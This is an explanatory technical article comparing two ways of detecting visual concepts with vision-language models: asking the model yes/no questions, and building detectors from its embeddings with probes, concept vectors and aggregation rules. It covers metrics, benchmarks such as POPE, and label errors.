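# Asking a vision-language model whether a concept is present, compared with detectors built from its embeddings

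## Two ways to detect a concept in an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images together with text. Given a photograph and a question about it, most current ones generate a text answer piece by piece. One basic job for such a model is concept detection, which means deciding whether an image contains something a person can name. The concept can be a part, a material, a colour or an object such as a dog, as long as a person could look at the image and mark it present or absent.

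A vision-language model can be used in two ways to decide whether an image contains a concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) includes a picture of a dog reflected in a car mirror. A prompted detector gives the model this picture, asks whether it contains a dog, and uses the model's "Yes" or "No" as the label. An embedding detector instead uses the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that the model computes for each small region of the picture before it answers. Some direction in the space of these vectors roughly represents "dog". The further a region's vector points in that direction, the higher the region's score, and if the scores are high enough, the detector labels the dog "present".

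The scores are noisier in practice than in this sketch. Goldberg and colleagues scored the regions of the picture for "animal" and for "person", using vectors from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Both concepts scored high over the same area, although the picture contains no person. Many regions of the car scored no higher for "car" than the background did. A few regions had extreme scores, but only for concepts that the picture contained, so these regions distinguished the concepts that were present from those that were not.

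### From pixels to a word

Most open models that answer questions about images share a three-part design, described in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026). A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector converts these into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model processes them along with the words of the question. In Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the small models studied in the paper, the encoder has about 300 million parameters, the projector 100 million and the language model 1.7 billion.

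The first steps are similar across models. Graphcore Research's *Llama 3.2 Vision*, a walkthrough of the Meta model's code, gives the exact sizes for that model. Software resizes and pads the photograph to fit four square tiles, each 560 pixels on a side, then cuts each tile into 1,600 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch contains 588 numbers. One matrix multiplication turns these into a vector of 1,280 numbers, and the model adds another vector that marks the patch's position in the picture.

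The patch vectors then pass through forty layers, each of which updates the vector for every patch. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between patches, so after a few layers the vector for the dog's ear also contains some information about the rest of the dog and the mirror around it. A patch's vector at a given layer is its embedding at that layer.

Text goes through a similar process. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token has an embedding at every layer of the language model. Researchers also call image patches tokens. Many vision encoders add a CLS token (short for "classification"), which doesn't correspond to any patch and whose embedding summarizes the whole image.

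Models differ in how the patch vectors reach the language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers models of both designs. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, the converted patch vectors enter the prompt as additional tokens and pass through the same layers as the word tokens. At the end of the prompt, the language model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next. In the simplest case, the first token picked is "Yes" or "No", which is the prompted detector's label.

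Llama 3.2 Vision takes in the image through cross-attention layers rather than as patches in its prompt. Meta added eight of these layers to a finished text model, one for every four ordinary layers. An ordinary layer updates each word's vector with information from the words before it, while a cross-attention layer uses information from the image. The word's vector supplies a query, and each patch supplies a key and a value. The word's vector then takes in an average of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. In a walk-through of the model, Graphcore Research asked it what colour shirt the person to the left of a laptop was wearing, and in one of the later cross-attention layers the weights for the word "laptop" fell mainly on the laptop in the picture. Graphcore Research treats maps of these weights as only a rough indication, because 256 separate attention heads contribute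 to the answer.

Meta's Llama Team describes the design in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The team found that encoders trained to match images to captions lose fine detail about where things are. The cross-attention layers therefore receive each patch's embedding from five intermediate layers of the encoder as well as the last, for a total of 7,680 numbers per patch. During this training, the team updated the encoder and the cross-attention layers but kept the text model's weights frozen. For speech, the team chose the other design and fed the sound vectors in as tokens so that they could mix directly with text.

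This difference in architecture affects how embeddings can be compared with answers. In a LLaVA-type model, the patch that shows the dog has an embedding at every layer from the encoder to the end of the language model, so a researcher can follow the concept through the whole model. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the patch embeddings stop at the encoder, and any information the model carries about the dog after that has to be in the vectors of words. An embedding detector that scores this model's patches therefore tests only the encoder, while the prompted detector tests the whole model, including the language model.

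### CLIP matches but does not answer

Researchers also call CLIP a vision-language model, although it generates no text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted the encoders to raise the cosine of the angle between the image and text vectors of each true pair and lower it for every wrong combination in the batch.

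To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes texts such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat" and picks the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. CLIP outputs one number per text, so it can rank "dog" above "cat" but can't output "no". To decide whether a dog is present, the user has to supply either other labels to compare against or a cut-off. A prompted detector, as the term is used here, therefore needs a generative model, which can output "yes" or "no" as text.

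CLIP is still relevant, partly because many generative models use encoders of its kind as their front end. Llama 3.2 Vision has a CLIP-trained encoder, and LLaVA-OneVision has SigLIP, a close relative. CLIP also provided an early comparison between words and vectors. The text vector for "A photo of a dog" acts as the weights of a linear classifier on image vectors, so Radford and colleagues could compare it with a linear classifier trained on labelled images, using the same image vectors for both. The text-based classifier scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower on most datasets and came within 3 points on only five. Even so, it did as well on average as a classifier trained on four labelled images per class.

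Both classifiers used the same image vectors, so the image encoder cannot be the cause of that shortfall. The vectors contained information that the wording did not extract. A generative model has a language model between the image vectors and the reply, which adds many more places where information can be lost but also much more capacity to interpret the question.

### Probes, thresholds and scores

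The classifier trained on labelled images in that experiment is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's embeddings while the model stays unchanged. It learns a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* from the examples. For a new embedding *z*, it computes *w* · *z* + *b*, where the dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. If the value is above zero, the probe classifies the concept as present. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, Alain and Bengio introduced probes in 2016 to see how well successive layers of an image classifier separate its classes.

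A probe can draw only a flat boundary, so high accuracy on new images is evidence that the embedding holds the information in a simple, linear form. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because it may be there in a form the probe cannot detect. When Theodoridis and colleagues call a concept absent from part of a model, they mean that it is absent in linear form.

Any detector that computes a score also needs a threshold, the value above which the label becomes "present". A low threshold catches more of the dogs and raises more false alarms. Take an invented test with 100 images, 20 of which contain a dog:

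| | Detector outputs "dog" | Detector outputs "no dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Image contains a dog | 16 | 4 |
| Image contains no dog | 9 | 71 |

Precision is the share of the detector's "dog" labels that are right, here 16 out of 25, or 0.64. Recall is the share of the actual dogs that it found, 16 out of 20, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

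The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so high recall alone does not give a detector a good F1. If a higher threshold leaves only 12 "dog" labels, all of them correct, precision rises to 1, recall drops to 0.60, and F1 is 0.75, slightly higher than before.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The detector in the table labels 87 images correctly, but one that always output "no dog" would label 80 correctly while finding no dogs, which gives it an F1 of zero. F1 leaves out the 71 images in the bottom right corner, so it depends on how common the concept is. A detector that outputs "dog" for every image gets an F1 of 0.33 when a fifth of the images contain dogs and 0.67 when half do. F1 scores for rare and common concepts are therefore not directly comparable.

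AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a detector without requiring a choice of threshold. As the threshold varies, the curve plots recall against the share of dogless images wrongly flagged. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with a dog scores higher than a randomly chosen image without one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC suits embedding detectors because they produce graded scores. A bare "Yes" or "No" gives only one point on the plot, so AUROC suits prompted detectors only if the experimenter extracts a graded score, such as the probability of "Yes".

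### Where the comparison came from

The concept vectors that embedding detectors use come from work on a different problem. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) used concept activation vectors to test whether an image classifier's prediction of "zebra" depends on stripes. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records their embeddings at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector. In some experiments, about thirty pictures of the concept were enough.

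Kim and colleagues then measured how the network's zebra score *h* changes when an embedding moves a tiny step along *v*, which is the directional derivative ∇*h* · *v*. The share of zebra pictures for which it is positive shows how often stripes raise the zebra score. This measures a concept's influence on the network's decision, and a concept can be plainly present in an image without influencing that decision. The same vectors could also sort pictures by how much of a concept they showed. When they ranked pictures of stripes by closeness to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

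That ranking is a reason for some caution, since a vector picks up whatever its examples have in common, including suits and ties. A more serious problem is that any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and rejecting vectors whose results were inconsistent across runs.

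Every new concept therefore required a new set of labelled examples. Generative vision-language models removed that requirement, because a user can look for leather instead of dogs by changing one word of the question. Goldberg and colleagues describe such prompting as a way to avoid concept vectors, and they use it as a baseline for their own embedding detector. The detector beat prompting on all six of their main datasets. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, its F1 was 0.83, against 0.69 for prompting.

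If a score computed from the embeddings finds the dog but the model's reply misses it, the model may hold information that its answers do not use. Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a perceptual failure, the information needed for the answer is not linearly encoded in the last layer. In a cognitive failure, a probe can find the information there, but the model still answers wrongly. A self-driving car that overlooks a pedestrian behaves the same way in both cases, but the fix differs, because a better encoder will not help a model that already encodes the pedestrian well.

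The probe-answer gap is the difference between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers. A probe could be more accurate simply because it has learned from labelled images what the annotators count as a dog, whereas the prompted detector has only the word "dog". We must rule out this explanation before using the gap to tell these cases apart.

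## How a question becomes a detector

For their prompted detector, Goldberg and colleagues use the prompt "Is the concept of c present in the following? x", where c is the concept's name and x is the image or, in the experiments on text, a passage. The prompted detector in the study is always Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct because it is the only model in their main experiments that can output words. The others, CLIP and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, output only vectors.

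The model generates its reply by greedy decoding, appending the highest-scoring token at every step. This involves no randomness, so the same picture and question should produce the same reply each time. The detector outputs "present" if and only if the reply is "Yes".

### From the reply to a label

The template includes no instruction to reply in one word, and the published rule does not cover longer replies. Read literally, the rule counts "Yes, there is a dog in the mirror", "There is a dog" and "It is hard to tell" all as negatives. The effect depends on how often the model gives longer replies. In the earlier invented test, the detector flagged 25 of 100 images and found 16 of the 20 dogs. Suppose five of the 25 positive replies were full sentences, four of them for real dogs. The literal rule leaves 20 flagged images, 12 of them right. Precision and recall are both 0.60, and F1 falls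 from 0.71 to 0.60, although the model's replies have not changed.

A looser parser that accepts any reply beginning with "Yes" recovers all five replies here, but it would also accept "Yes, if a toy counts", and it still misses "There is a dog". An experimenter can instead add "Answer with Yes or No only" to the question and count the replies that break the format. Without that count, the experimenter can't tell how much of a prompted detector's error comes from the parser.

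The concept's name also affects the answer. Goldberg and colleagues took their concepts from the label lists of existing datasets, which include "tvmonitor", "plaything" and "plastic-opaque". A model can probably interpret these, but "indoor" is harder because in COCO it is the heading for a group of objects that includes books, clocks and vases. A photograph of an empty hallway is indoors in the ordinary sense, so "Yes" is a reasonable answer, but it is wrong under COCO's labels. "Outdoor" and "sports" are also group headings. An embedding detector trained on the labels learns from the pictures and doesn't use the name.

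### A graded score from the first token

A bare "Yes" gives no indication of how close the model was to "No". That information is in the vocabulary scores from which the software picks the first token. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits and written *z*, into probabilities:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j), with the sum taken over all tokens j

An experimenter can take the logits of "Yes" and "No", ignore the rest, and compute

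P(yes) = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z(yes) − z(no)))

If the logit for "Yes" is 1.2 and the logit for "No" is 0.7, the difference is 0.5 and P(yes) is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. If the logit for "Yes" were 6.2 instead, P(yes) would be above 0.99. Greedy decoding produces "Yes" in both cases.

The graded score also avoids some of the parsing trouble. Suppose the token "The" has a logit of 1.5 in the first case. Greedy decoding picks "The", the reply begins "The image shows", and the literal rule outputs "absent". P(yes) is still 0.62, because it depends only on the logits for "Yes" and "No". However, the experimenter is then scoring an answer that the model would not have given. If "Yes" and "No" together have only a small share of the total probability, their ratio may mean little. Vocabularies also tend to contain several versions of each word, such as "Yes", "yes"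 and either one with a space in front, so a careful experimenter adds up the probabilities of each word's versions.

With a graded score, the detector can use any threshold. Requiring P(yes) to exceed *t* is the same as requiring the difference between the logits to exceed ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)). At a threshold of 0.7, the difference must exceed 0.85, so the picture with a difference of 0.5 changes from "present" to "absent". Varying *t* traces out the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. Choosing the best *t* requires labelled images, which is one way a comparison between detectors can become unfair.

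P(yes) has a simple relation to the linear probe. In most language models, the logit of a token is the dot product of a fixed vector *u* for that token with the final embedding *h* at the last position in the prompt, after normalization. The difference between the two logits is then

z(yes) − z(no) = (u(yes) − u(no)) · h

Choosing between "Yes" and "No" is therefore a linear classification of the embedding *h*, with a weight vector of u(yes) − u(no) and an offset of zero. This weight vector is the same for every concept. Only *h* changes with the question, so the layers before it have to combine the picture with the concept word, such as "dog", and place the result on the right side of one fixed boundary. A trained probe can use a different direction for each concept, at any layer.

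### Choices in the prompt

"Is there a dog in the image?" and "Is the concept of dog present in the following?" are different questions. An image of a bag of dog food, or of a kennel with a name over the door, arguably involves the concept of a dog without containing one. Goldberg and colleagues used a single template, so their baseline measures only one phrasing. Their 95% bootstrap intervals do not cover the effect of wording, because a bootstrap resamples the data but keeps the question fixed. Estimating that effect requires running several paraphrases on the same images and reporting the spread.

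When the prompt lists the answers, as in "Answer yes or no", their order may bias the model towards the first option. If this bias adds a constant *b* to the logit difference *s* in one order and subtracts it in the other, the two runs give *s* + *b* and *s* − *b*, and their average is *s*. The average may be off if the bias isn't constant, but running both orders still shows how many labels flip.

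The model can be asked about one concept at a time or about all of them at once. The SuperActivator study lists 29 COCO concepts, so labelling all 5,000 images takes 145,000 runs with a separate question for each concept, but only 5,000 with a prompt that covers all 29. With the combined prompt, the answers are not independent, because the model generates each token from the text before it. After writing "fork" and "knife", it may be more likely to add "plate". The resulting list also gives no first-token score for each concept, and an omission may mean either that the model classified the concept as absent or that it ended the list early.

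Adding a definition to the name can fix the mismatch over "indoor", for example by stating that the label means a book, a clock, a vase or another object on the dataset's list. Labelled examples in the prompt can fix mismatches over unwritten conventions, such as whether a computer monitor counts as a television. But if the answer to most of the examples is "Yes", the model may continue the pattern. Including examples also changes the comparison, because a prompted detector in the strict sense uses no training examples.

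An experimenter can also let the model reason before it answers. The parser then has to look for the answer at the end of the reply. P(yes) is less informative there, because once the model has written "so the animal in the mirror is a dog", the answer is nearly settled and its probability mostly reflects agreement with that sentence. A better graded score comes from sampling several replies with some randomness and taking the share that end in "Yes".

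More steps do not guarantee better answers to simple questions about presence. *SpecLook* (2026) compares methods for models that work as agents and can inspect an image in several steps. The SpecLook method, which accepts some answers after a single view, was more accurate than the agent on every set of yes/no questions about objects, with either of two underlying models. The method also differs from the agent in other ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning, but it is a reason to test short answers before using longer reasoning.

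### The tendency to answer yes

Some models answer "Yes" to almost any question about what an image contains. The standard test for this is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). It prompts the model with questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" and compares the replies with the dataset's annotations. It doesn't use a linear probe, despite the word "Probing" in its name.

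Half of the questions are about objects that the annotations list for the image. The other half are about absent objects, and POPE selects these in three ways:

- Random negatives are any objects in the dataset that the image does not contain.
- Popular negatives are the absent objects that occur most often across the dataset.
- Adversarial negatives are absent objects that often occur together with the ones in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate and a knife.

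A model that guesses from context should do worst on the adversarial negatives, because the context suggests the wrong answer. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), the full benchmark uses 500 images from each of three datasets, with three positive and three negative questions per image for each kind of negative. That makes 3,000 questions for each combination of dataset and kind of negative, and 27,000 in all.

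Several models from 2023 failed in a very uniform way. The table gives three of the results in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, in percent:

| Model | Negatives | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | Random | 50.03 | 50.02 | 100.00 | 66.68 | 99.97 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Popular | 50.63 | 50.32 | 99.27 | 66.79 | 98.63 |
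| MultiModal-GPT | Adversarial | 50.00 | 50.00 | 100.00 | 66.67 | 100.00 |

The accuracy is no better than chance, and the F1 of 67 is what a model would get on any balanced test by always answering "Yes". mPLUG-Owl's recall and share of "Yes" answers imply that it answered "No" to about 30 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects, or 2%. POPE reports the share of "Yes" answers next to F1 because F1 alone can hide this bias.

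When a test asks about every concept in every image, most concepts have far more negatives than positives, so a bias toward answering "Yes" would severely lower a prompted detector's F1. A strict parser has the opposite effect, because it counts every reply except a plain "Yes" as "absent". The share of positive labels reflects both effects, so it measures the detector as a whole and may understate the model's own bias.

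A model biased towards "Yes" can still have good information about the image. Suppose that the logit difference is between 2 and 4 for pictures with a dog, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for pictures without one. Greedy decoding outputs "Yes" for all of them, so accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, but a threshold of 1.75 separates the two groups perfectly. We can't tell from MultiModal-GPT's yes/no answers whether a threshold would have worked for it too. We would need its logits, and if they were the same for present and absent objects, no threshold would help.

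POPE covers only objects. *H-POPE* (2024) extends it to attributes such as colour, with a second round of questions about the objects that are present. In one of its question sets, the false attributes come from other objects in the same picture. If a red car stands beside a blue van, the question is whether the van is red. A model can detect both colours and still fail because it doesn't link each colour to the right object. Concept detection for "red" requires only that the colour appear somewhere in the image. Experimenters have to make clear in the prompt which of the two they mean.

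### Errors in the labels

The accuracy of POPE's answer key depends on the annotations behind it, and its most commonly used version relies on COCO's labels for 80 object classes. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) gives examples of labeling errors. Annotators labeled a plate as a bowl and a computer monitor as a TV, and they confused carriages with cars. People could not decide whether a table with a bag on it and no food was a dining table. Bowls, TVs, cars and dining tables are among the COCO concepts in the SuperActivator study, so similar errors may affect its scores too.

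Missing labels particularly distort a test of yes-bias. If a picture contains a chair that no annotator marked, POPE can select "chair" as an absent object. It then counts a model's correct "Yes" as a false alarm, which makes the model look more biased toward "Yes" than it is.

*RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the benchmark's COCO images and evaluated models against the new labels. The label errors were unevenly distributed across the question subsets, and the ranking of the models changed notably. Uneven errors do more harm than the same number spread evenly, because they penalize models that lean toward one answer more than models that lean toward the other.

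The relabelling also removed questions that had no clear answer. *SpecLook* reports that 2,774 of the random questions remained, 2,727 of the popular ones and 2,684 of the adversarial ones. Each set started with 3,000, so 7.5%, 9.1% and 10.5% were ambiguous. The adversarial set lost the most, plausibly because an object that usually goes with the scene is the most likely to be half visible or arguable.

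For a recent system, most of the apparent mistakes were in the labels. *SpecLook* reports 234 wrong answers on POPE among those its method accepted after a single view. Under the new labels, 137 of these were correct, 41 were dropped because their questions were removed, and 56 were still wrong. Of all the accepted answers, 98.0% were correct under the new labels. The method selected these answers as safe to accept, so real mistakes should be rarer among them than among the model's answers in general. Even so, when a model makes this few mistakes, a difference of one or two points on the original POPE could come entirely from the labels.

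Bad labels also distort the evaluation of graded scores. *SpecLook* includes a score for how reliable each answer is, and the AUROC measures how well that score separates right answers from wrong ones. When the labels changed but the answers stayed the same, the AUROC rose from 80.5% to 89.6% with one underlying model and from 80.4% to 89.0% with the other. In this case, the methods ranked in the same order under both sets of labels, with SpecLook first. Its lead over SpecEyes, another method, on the adversarial questions grew slightly, from 1.3 points to 1.6 or 1.8.

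### Comparing an image with a phrase

In papers on CLIP, "prompting" instead means having CLIP score an image against a phrase such as "a photo of a red wing". Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, called this concept prompting and used it to test whether models trained on images and captions learn simple concepts as a by-product. They studied CLIP and two models that combine image and text information inside the network, ViLT and ALBEF.

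Datasets that label every simple concept in every image were scarce, so Yun and colleagues used an indirect test. They scored each image against a list of concepts, which for birds included the colours and shapes of body parts. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from these scores. For a red-winged blackbird, a good classifier should give high weights to black plumage and red wings and weights near zero to everything else.

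The classifiers did well at naming species and at recognizing new combinations of objects and states. To test whether they did so for the right reasons, Yun and colleagues replaced the model's concept scores with human annotations and ran the classifier again. If it had learned the right combination of concepts for each species, it should have done about as well as a classifier trained on the human annotations from the start. It did much worse, and they concluded that the models had not learned these concepts in a form that people would recognize.

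Low marks on this test do not show that the colours are missing from the embedding. In their own illustration, a model confuses the green of the background with the colour of the bird, and the classifier learns that green is evidence for a red-winged blackbird. The picture does contain green, so the score for "green" would correctly detect a colour in the image but wrongly describe the bird. H-POPE tests the same distinction with the van and the car.

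Two of the same researchers took part in a later study with a more optimistic result. In *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier work had reached conflicting conclusions because of the phrases it used. Some phrases included the species name, so given "California gull, which has a long, black tail", CLIP can match the image to "California gull" and ignore the tail. When Zang and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that each species had the wrong ones, classification accuracy stayed about the same across nine datasets, but it dropped sharply when they removed the species names instead. Other phrases were unsuitable because they described something nobody can verify from a photograph, such as "a nocturnal bird", or used specialist terms, such as "crested head pattern".

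The shuffling test is a useful control for any method that adds a description to a name. In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Image Recognition in Vision-Language Models through Human-like Concept Guidance*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that well-chosen descriptions do improve CLIP's classifications. They had a language model propose features that distinguish a class from similar ones, such as a hammerhead shark's hammer-shaped head. A dorsal fin would not help, since great white sharks have one too. They also adjusted the weight of each feature to the image, because a head may be hidden. The method outperformed its competitors across fifteen datasets. The two results are compatible if features help only when they distinguish the classes and are visible in the image. If the gain persisted with shuffled features, however, the extra words would be helping for some other reason.

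Zang and colleagues claim that visual concepts can be extracted from CLIP through its language interface, "without needing to probe their internal representations". They find the objects named in the three million image captions of Conceptual Captions, have a language model list visual features for each object, and keep the features for which CLIP's image scores best match the language model's information about the object. The phrases name no species, so "yellow legs" can apply to any bird. A single trained layer then maps the scores for these phrases to categories. Classification with these concepts was accurate on nine datasets, and human evaluators also judged the concepts' quality.

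This is good evidence that CLIP's embeddings carry many concepts that ordinary phrases can pick out. It is weaker evidence for the claim about probing, because a CLIP phrase score is already a measurement on an embedding, with the phrase's vector as the concept vector. The method only removes the need to train on images labelled for each concept. It also selects concepts that CLIP recognizes reliably, so its success doesn't show how well CLIP would do on a list that someone else drew up, such as one with the wicker, laminate and granite in the SuperActivator study.

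Zang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP's last projection layers, without human labels, to better match concepts to images. CLIP guessed the object in each picture, and the language model's list determined which concepts should score high for that object. A gull photographed from above would then count as an example of "white belly" even though its belly is out of sight. So although the phrase no longer names the species, the fine-tuned model may still partly score the concept by recognizing the species. Category accuracy cannot rule this out, because a score based on recognizing gulls also works well for identifying them. The human evaluations are better evidence, since people can check a concept against the picture.

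A direct test would use images labelled for each concept and compare the phrase's vector with one trained on examples. Radford and colleagues found a shortfall for whole categories, which is a reason to doubt that phrases capture everything a probe would.

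## How embeddings become a detector

In CLIP, the direction of the text vector for "a photo of a dog" represents dogs. Most models have no such text vector, so Goldberg and colleagues computed their concept vectors from the embeddings of images and, in the text experiments, of passages. Building a detector also requires choosing a layer, combining hundreds of patch scores into one score for the picture, and setting a threshold. On COCO, how the patch scores were combined mattered more than how the concept vector was computed.

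### Collecting the embeddings

The experimenter runs every picture through the model and saves the embeddings of each patch and the CLS token at several depths. To limit computation, Goldberg and colleagues used nine depths for Llama 3.2 Vision, from 2% to 100% of the way through the model, and six for CLIP. Llama and Qwen3-Embedding-4B have no CLS token for text, so the researchers averaged the token embeddings instead.

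The paper does not state which part of Llama supplied the patch embeddings, but it was almost certainly the vision encoder, since the language model has no patch vectors.

The next step is to normalize the embeddings and subtract their mean, separately for each layer. If every embedding had a value near 10 in its first entry, whatever the picture showed, any concept vector with a positive first entry would give every patch a high score. Subtracting the mean removes this shared part and leaves the differences between patches. Normalizing puts embeddings from different layers on a comparable scale. Both steps use statistics from the training images only, so the test images don't influence the detector.

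### Five recipes for a concept vector

The simplest concept vector is the mean prototype, which is the average of the embeddings of *n* positive examples:

v = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

For a vector that scores patches, the examples are patches that show the concept. The image datasets come with outlines of each object or material, so a patch inside the outline of a dog can be a positive example. For a vector that scores CLS tokens, one label per picture is enough.

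Averaging the embeddings of dog patches keeps everything the patches have in common, including what they share with other things. In an invented two-dimensional space, suppose dog patches lie at (3, 1), cat patches at (3, −1) and background patches at (−3, 0). The mean prototype for "dog" is then (3, 1), and its dot product is 10 with a dog patch, 8 with a cat patch and −9 with a background patch. This prototype would detect furry animals well but would be poor at telling dogs from cats.

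A linear separator avoids this because its training includes negative examples. In the invented space, the vector (1, 4) gives dogs a score of 7, cats −1 and the background −3. The separator is a linear probe without the offset *b*, and the concept vector is its weight vector. For an example with label *y*, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, training minimizes

loss = −y ln σ(v · z) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(v · z)), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

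The loss is small when positive examples score far above zero and negative ones far below. Its gradient is (σ(v · z) − y) z, so an example that the separator classifies confidently and correctly hardly changes the vector, while a confident mistake changes it a lot.

Goldberg and colleagues trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, in batches of 32, for up to 100 passes through the data. They used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01, which they halved every ten passes, and a weight decay of 0.0001, which keeps the weights small. Training stopped early if fifteen passes brought too little improvement. Without an offset, the boundary must pass through the origin, which is the average embedding once the data are centred. The detector's threshold later serves as the offset.

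The other three recipes find candidate directions without labels. K-means clustering starts with *k* centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps. The final centres, or centroids, are the candidate vectors. The study used 1,000 clusters for tokens and 50 for CLS embeddings, with at most 300 repetitions. It chose the cluster counts using an elbow curve, a plot of clustering error against *k* that flattens where adding clusters no longer reduces the error much.

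A cluster-based separator uses the same clusters, but the experimenter trains a linear separator to predict whether an embedding belongs to a cluster and keeps the separator's weight vector. This may remove directions that the cluster shares with its neighbours, just as an ordinary separator removes what dogs share with cats.

A sparse autoencoder turns an embedding *z* into a list of numbers *h*, most of them zero, from which a matrix *W* can rebuild it approximately:

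z ≈ W h

Training typically minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt embedding plus a penalty on the sizes of the numbers in *h*. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to represent each embedding with a few features. Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. Training these autoencoders takes a lot of computation, so Goldberg and colleagues used existing ones for CLIP, at 92% of its depth, and for Gemma-2-9B, a text model from Google, at 81%. They discarded features that responded to nearly every sample, to none, or only weakly.

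| Concept vector | What it is | Labels needed to compute it | Labels needed to match it to a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prototype | Average of positive embeddings | Positive examples | None |
| Linear separator | Weights of a classifier for the concept | Positive and negative examples | None |
| K-means centroid | Average of the embeddings in a cluster | None | Presence or absence in each validation sample |
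| Cluster-based separator | Weights of a classifier for a cluster | None | Presence or absence in each validation sample |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | A column of *W* | None | Presence or absence in each validation sample |

The centroids are unlabelled, so someone has to find out which of the 1,000 stands for "dog". Goldberg and colleagues tested the candidates as detectors on validation data, separate from the training and test data, and assigned each concept the vector with the highest F1. These methods are therefore unsupervised only until this matching step. They still save labour, because matching only requires labelling each image yes or no, without outlining where the concept appears.

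The match can also pick a direction that predicts the concept without representing it. Pascal, another of the image datasets, includes both trains and tracks as concepts. A cluster of track patches could be matched to "train" and then miss a train photographed from the platform, with the tracks out of sight. Because the chosen direction is the best of many candidates, part of its validation F1 is luck. The test score doesn't have that problem, since it comes from other pictures.

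### From patch scores to a label

The score of a patch is the dot product of its embedding with the concept vector:

s = ⟨z, v⟩

For a linear separator, this score is proportional to the patch's distance from the boundary, and is positive on the concept's side. For a centroid, it is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the centroid and the patch's embedding, provided all embeddings have the same length. A longer concept vector multiplies all the scores for its concept by the same factor, which makes no difference once each concept has its own threshold.

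The picture now has a score for every patch and one for the CLS token, but it needs a single score. The study compares five aggregation rules:

- Random token takes the score of one patch chosen by chance. It is a baseline, though attention spreads information around, so even a random patch may carry some trace of the concept.
- Last token takes the score of the last patch or word. In a language model, the last word's embedding can draw on everything before it. In an image, the last patch is just a place in the picture, and in Llama it may even be padding.
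- The mean averages the scores of all patches.
- CLS takes the score of the CLS token, with a concept vector built from CLS embeddings, because these occupy a different region of the space.
- The maximum takes the highest score of any patch.

Take two invented pictures with four patches each:

| | Patch scores for "dog" | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture with a dog | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 3.0 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
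| Picture without a dog | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

No threshold on the mean can separate the pictures, while any threshold between 0.9 and 3.0 works for the maximum. Choosing a random patch does worse than chance, because three of the four patches in the dog picture score lower than every patch in the other picture. The last patch works here because it happens to contain the dog, but if the dog moved to the opposite corner, the last patch would score 0.1.

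The maximum is vulnerable to stray scores. In a picture with hundreds of patches, one accidental high score is enough to cause a false alarm, but it hardly changes the mean. Which rule works better depends on how the scores of real patches are distributed. For COCO and Llama's embeddings, Goldberg and colleagues report these F1 scores, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.014:

| Concept vector | Random | Last | Mean | CLS | Maximum |
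|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prototype | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.551 | 0.531 | 0.754 |
| Linear separator | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.671 | 0.566 | 0.827 |
| K-means centroid | 0.318 | 0.294 | 0.605 | 0.430 | 0.730 |
| Cluster-based separator | 0.294 | 0.307 | 0.602 | 0.420 | 0.729 |

The maximum gives the best result for every kind of vector. Replacing the maximum with the mean in the best combination lowers the score by 0.156, while replacing the separator with the weakest vector lowers it by 0.098. So a clustering that used no outlines of dogs scores higher with the maximum than a fully supervised separator does with the mean.

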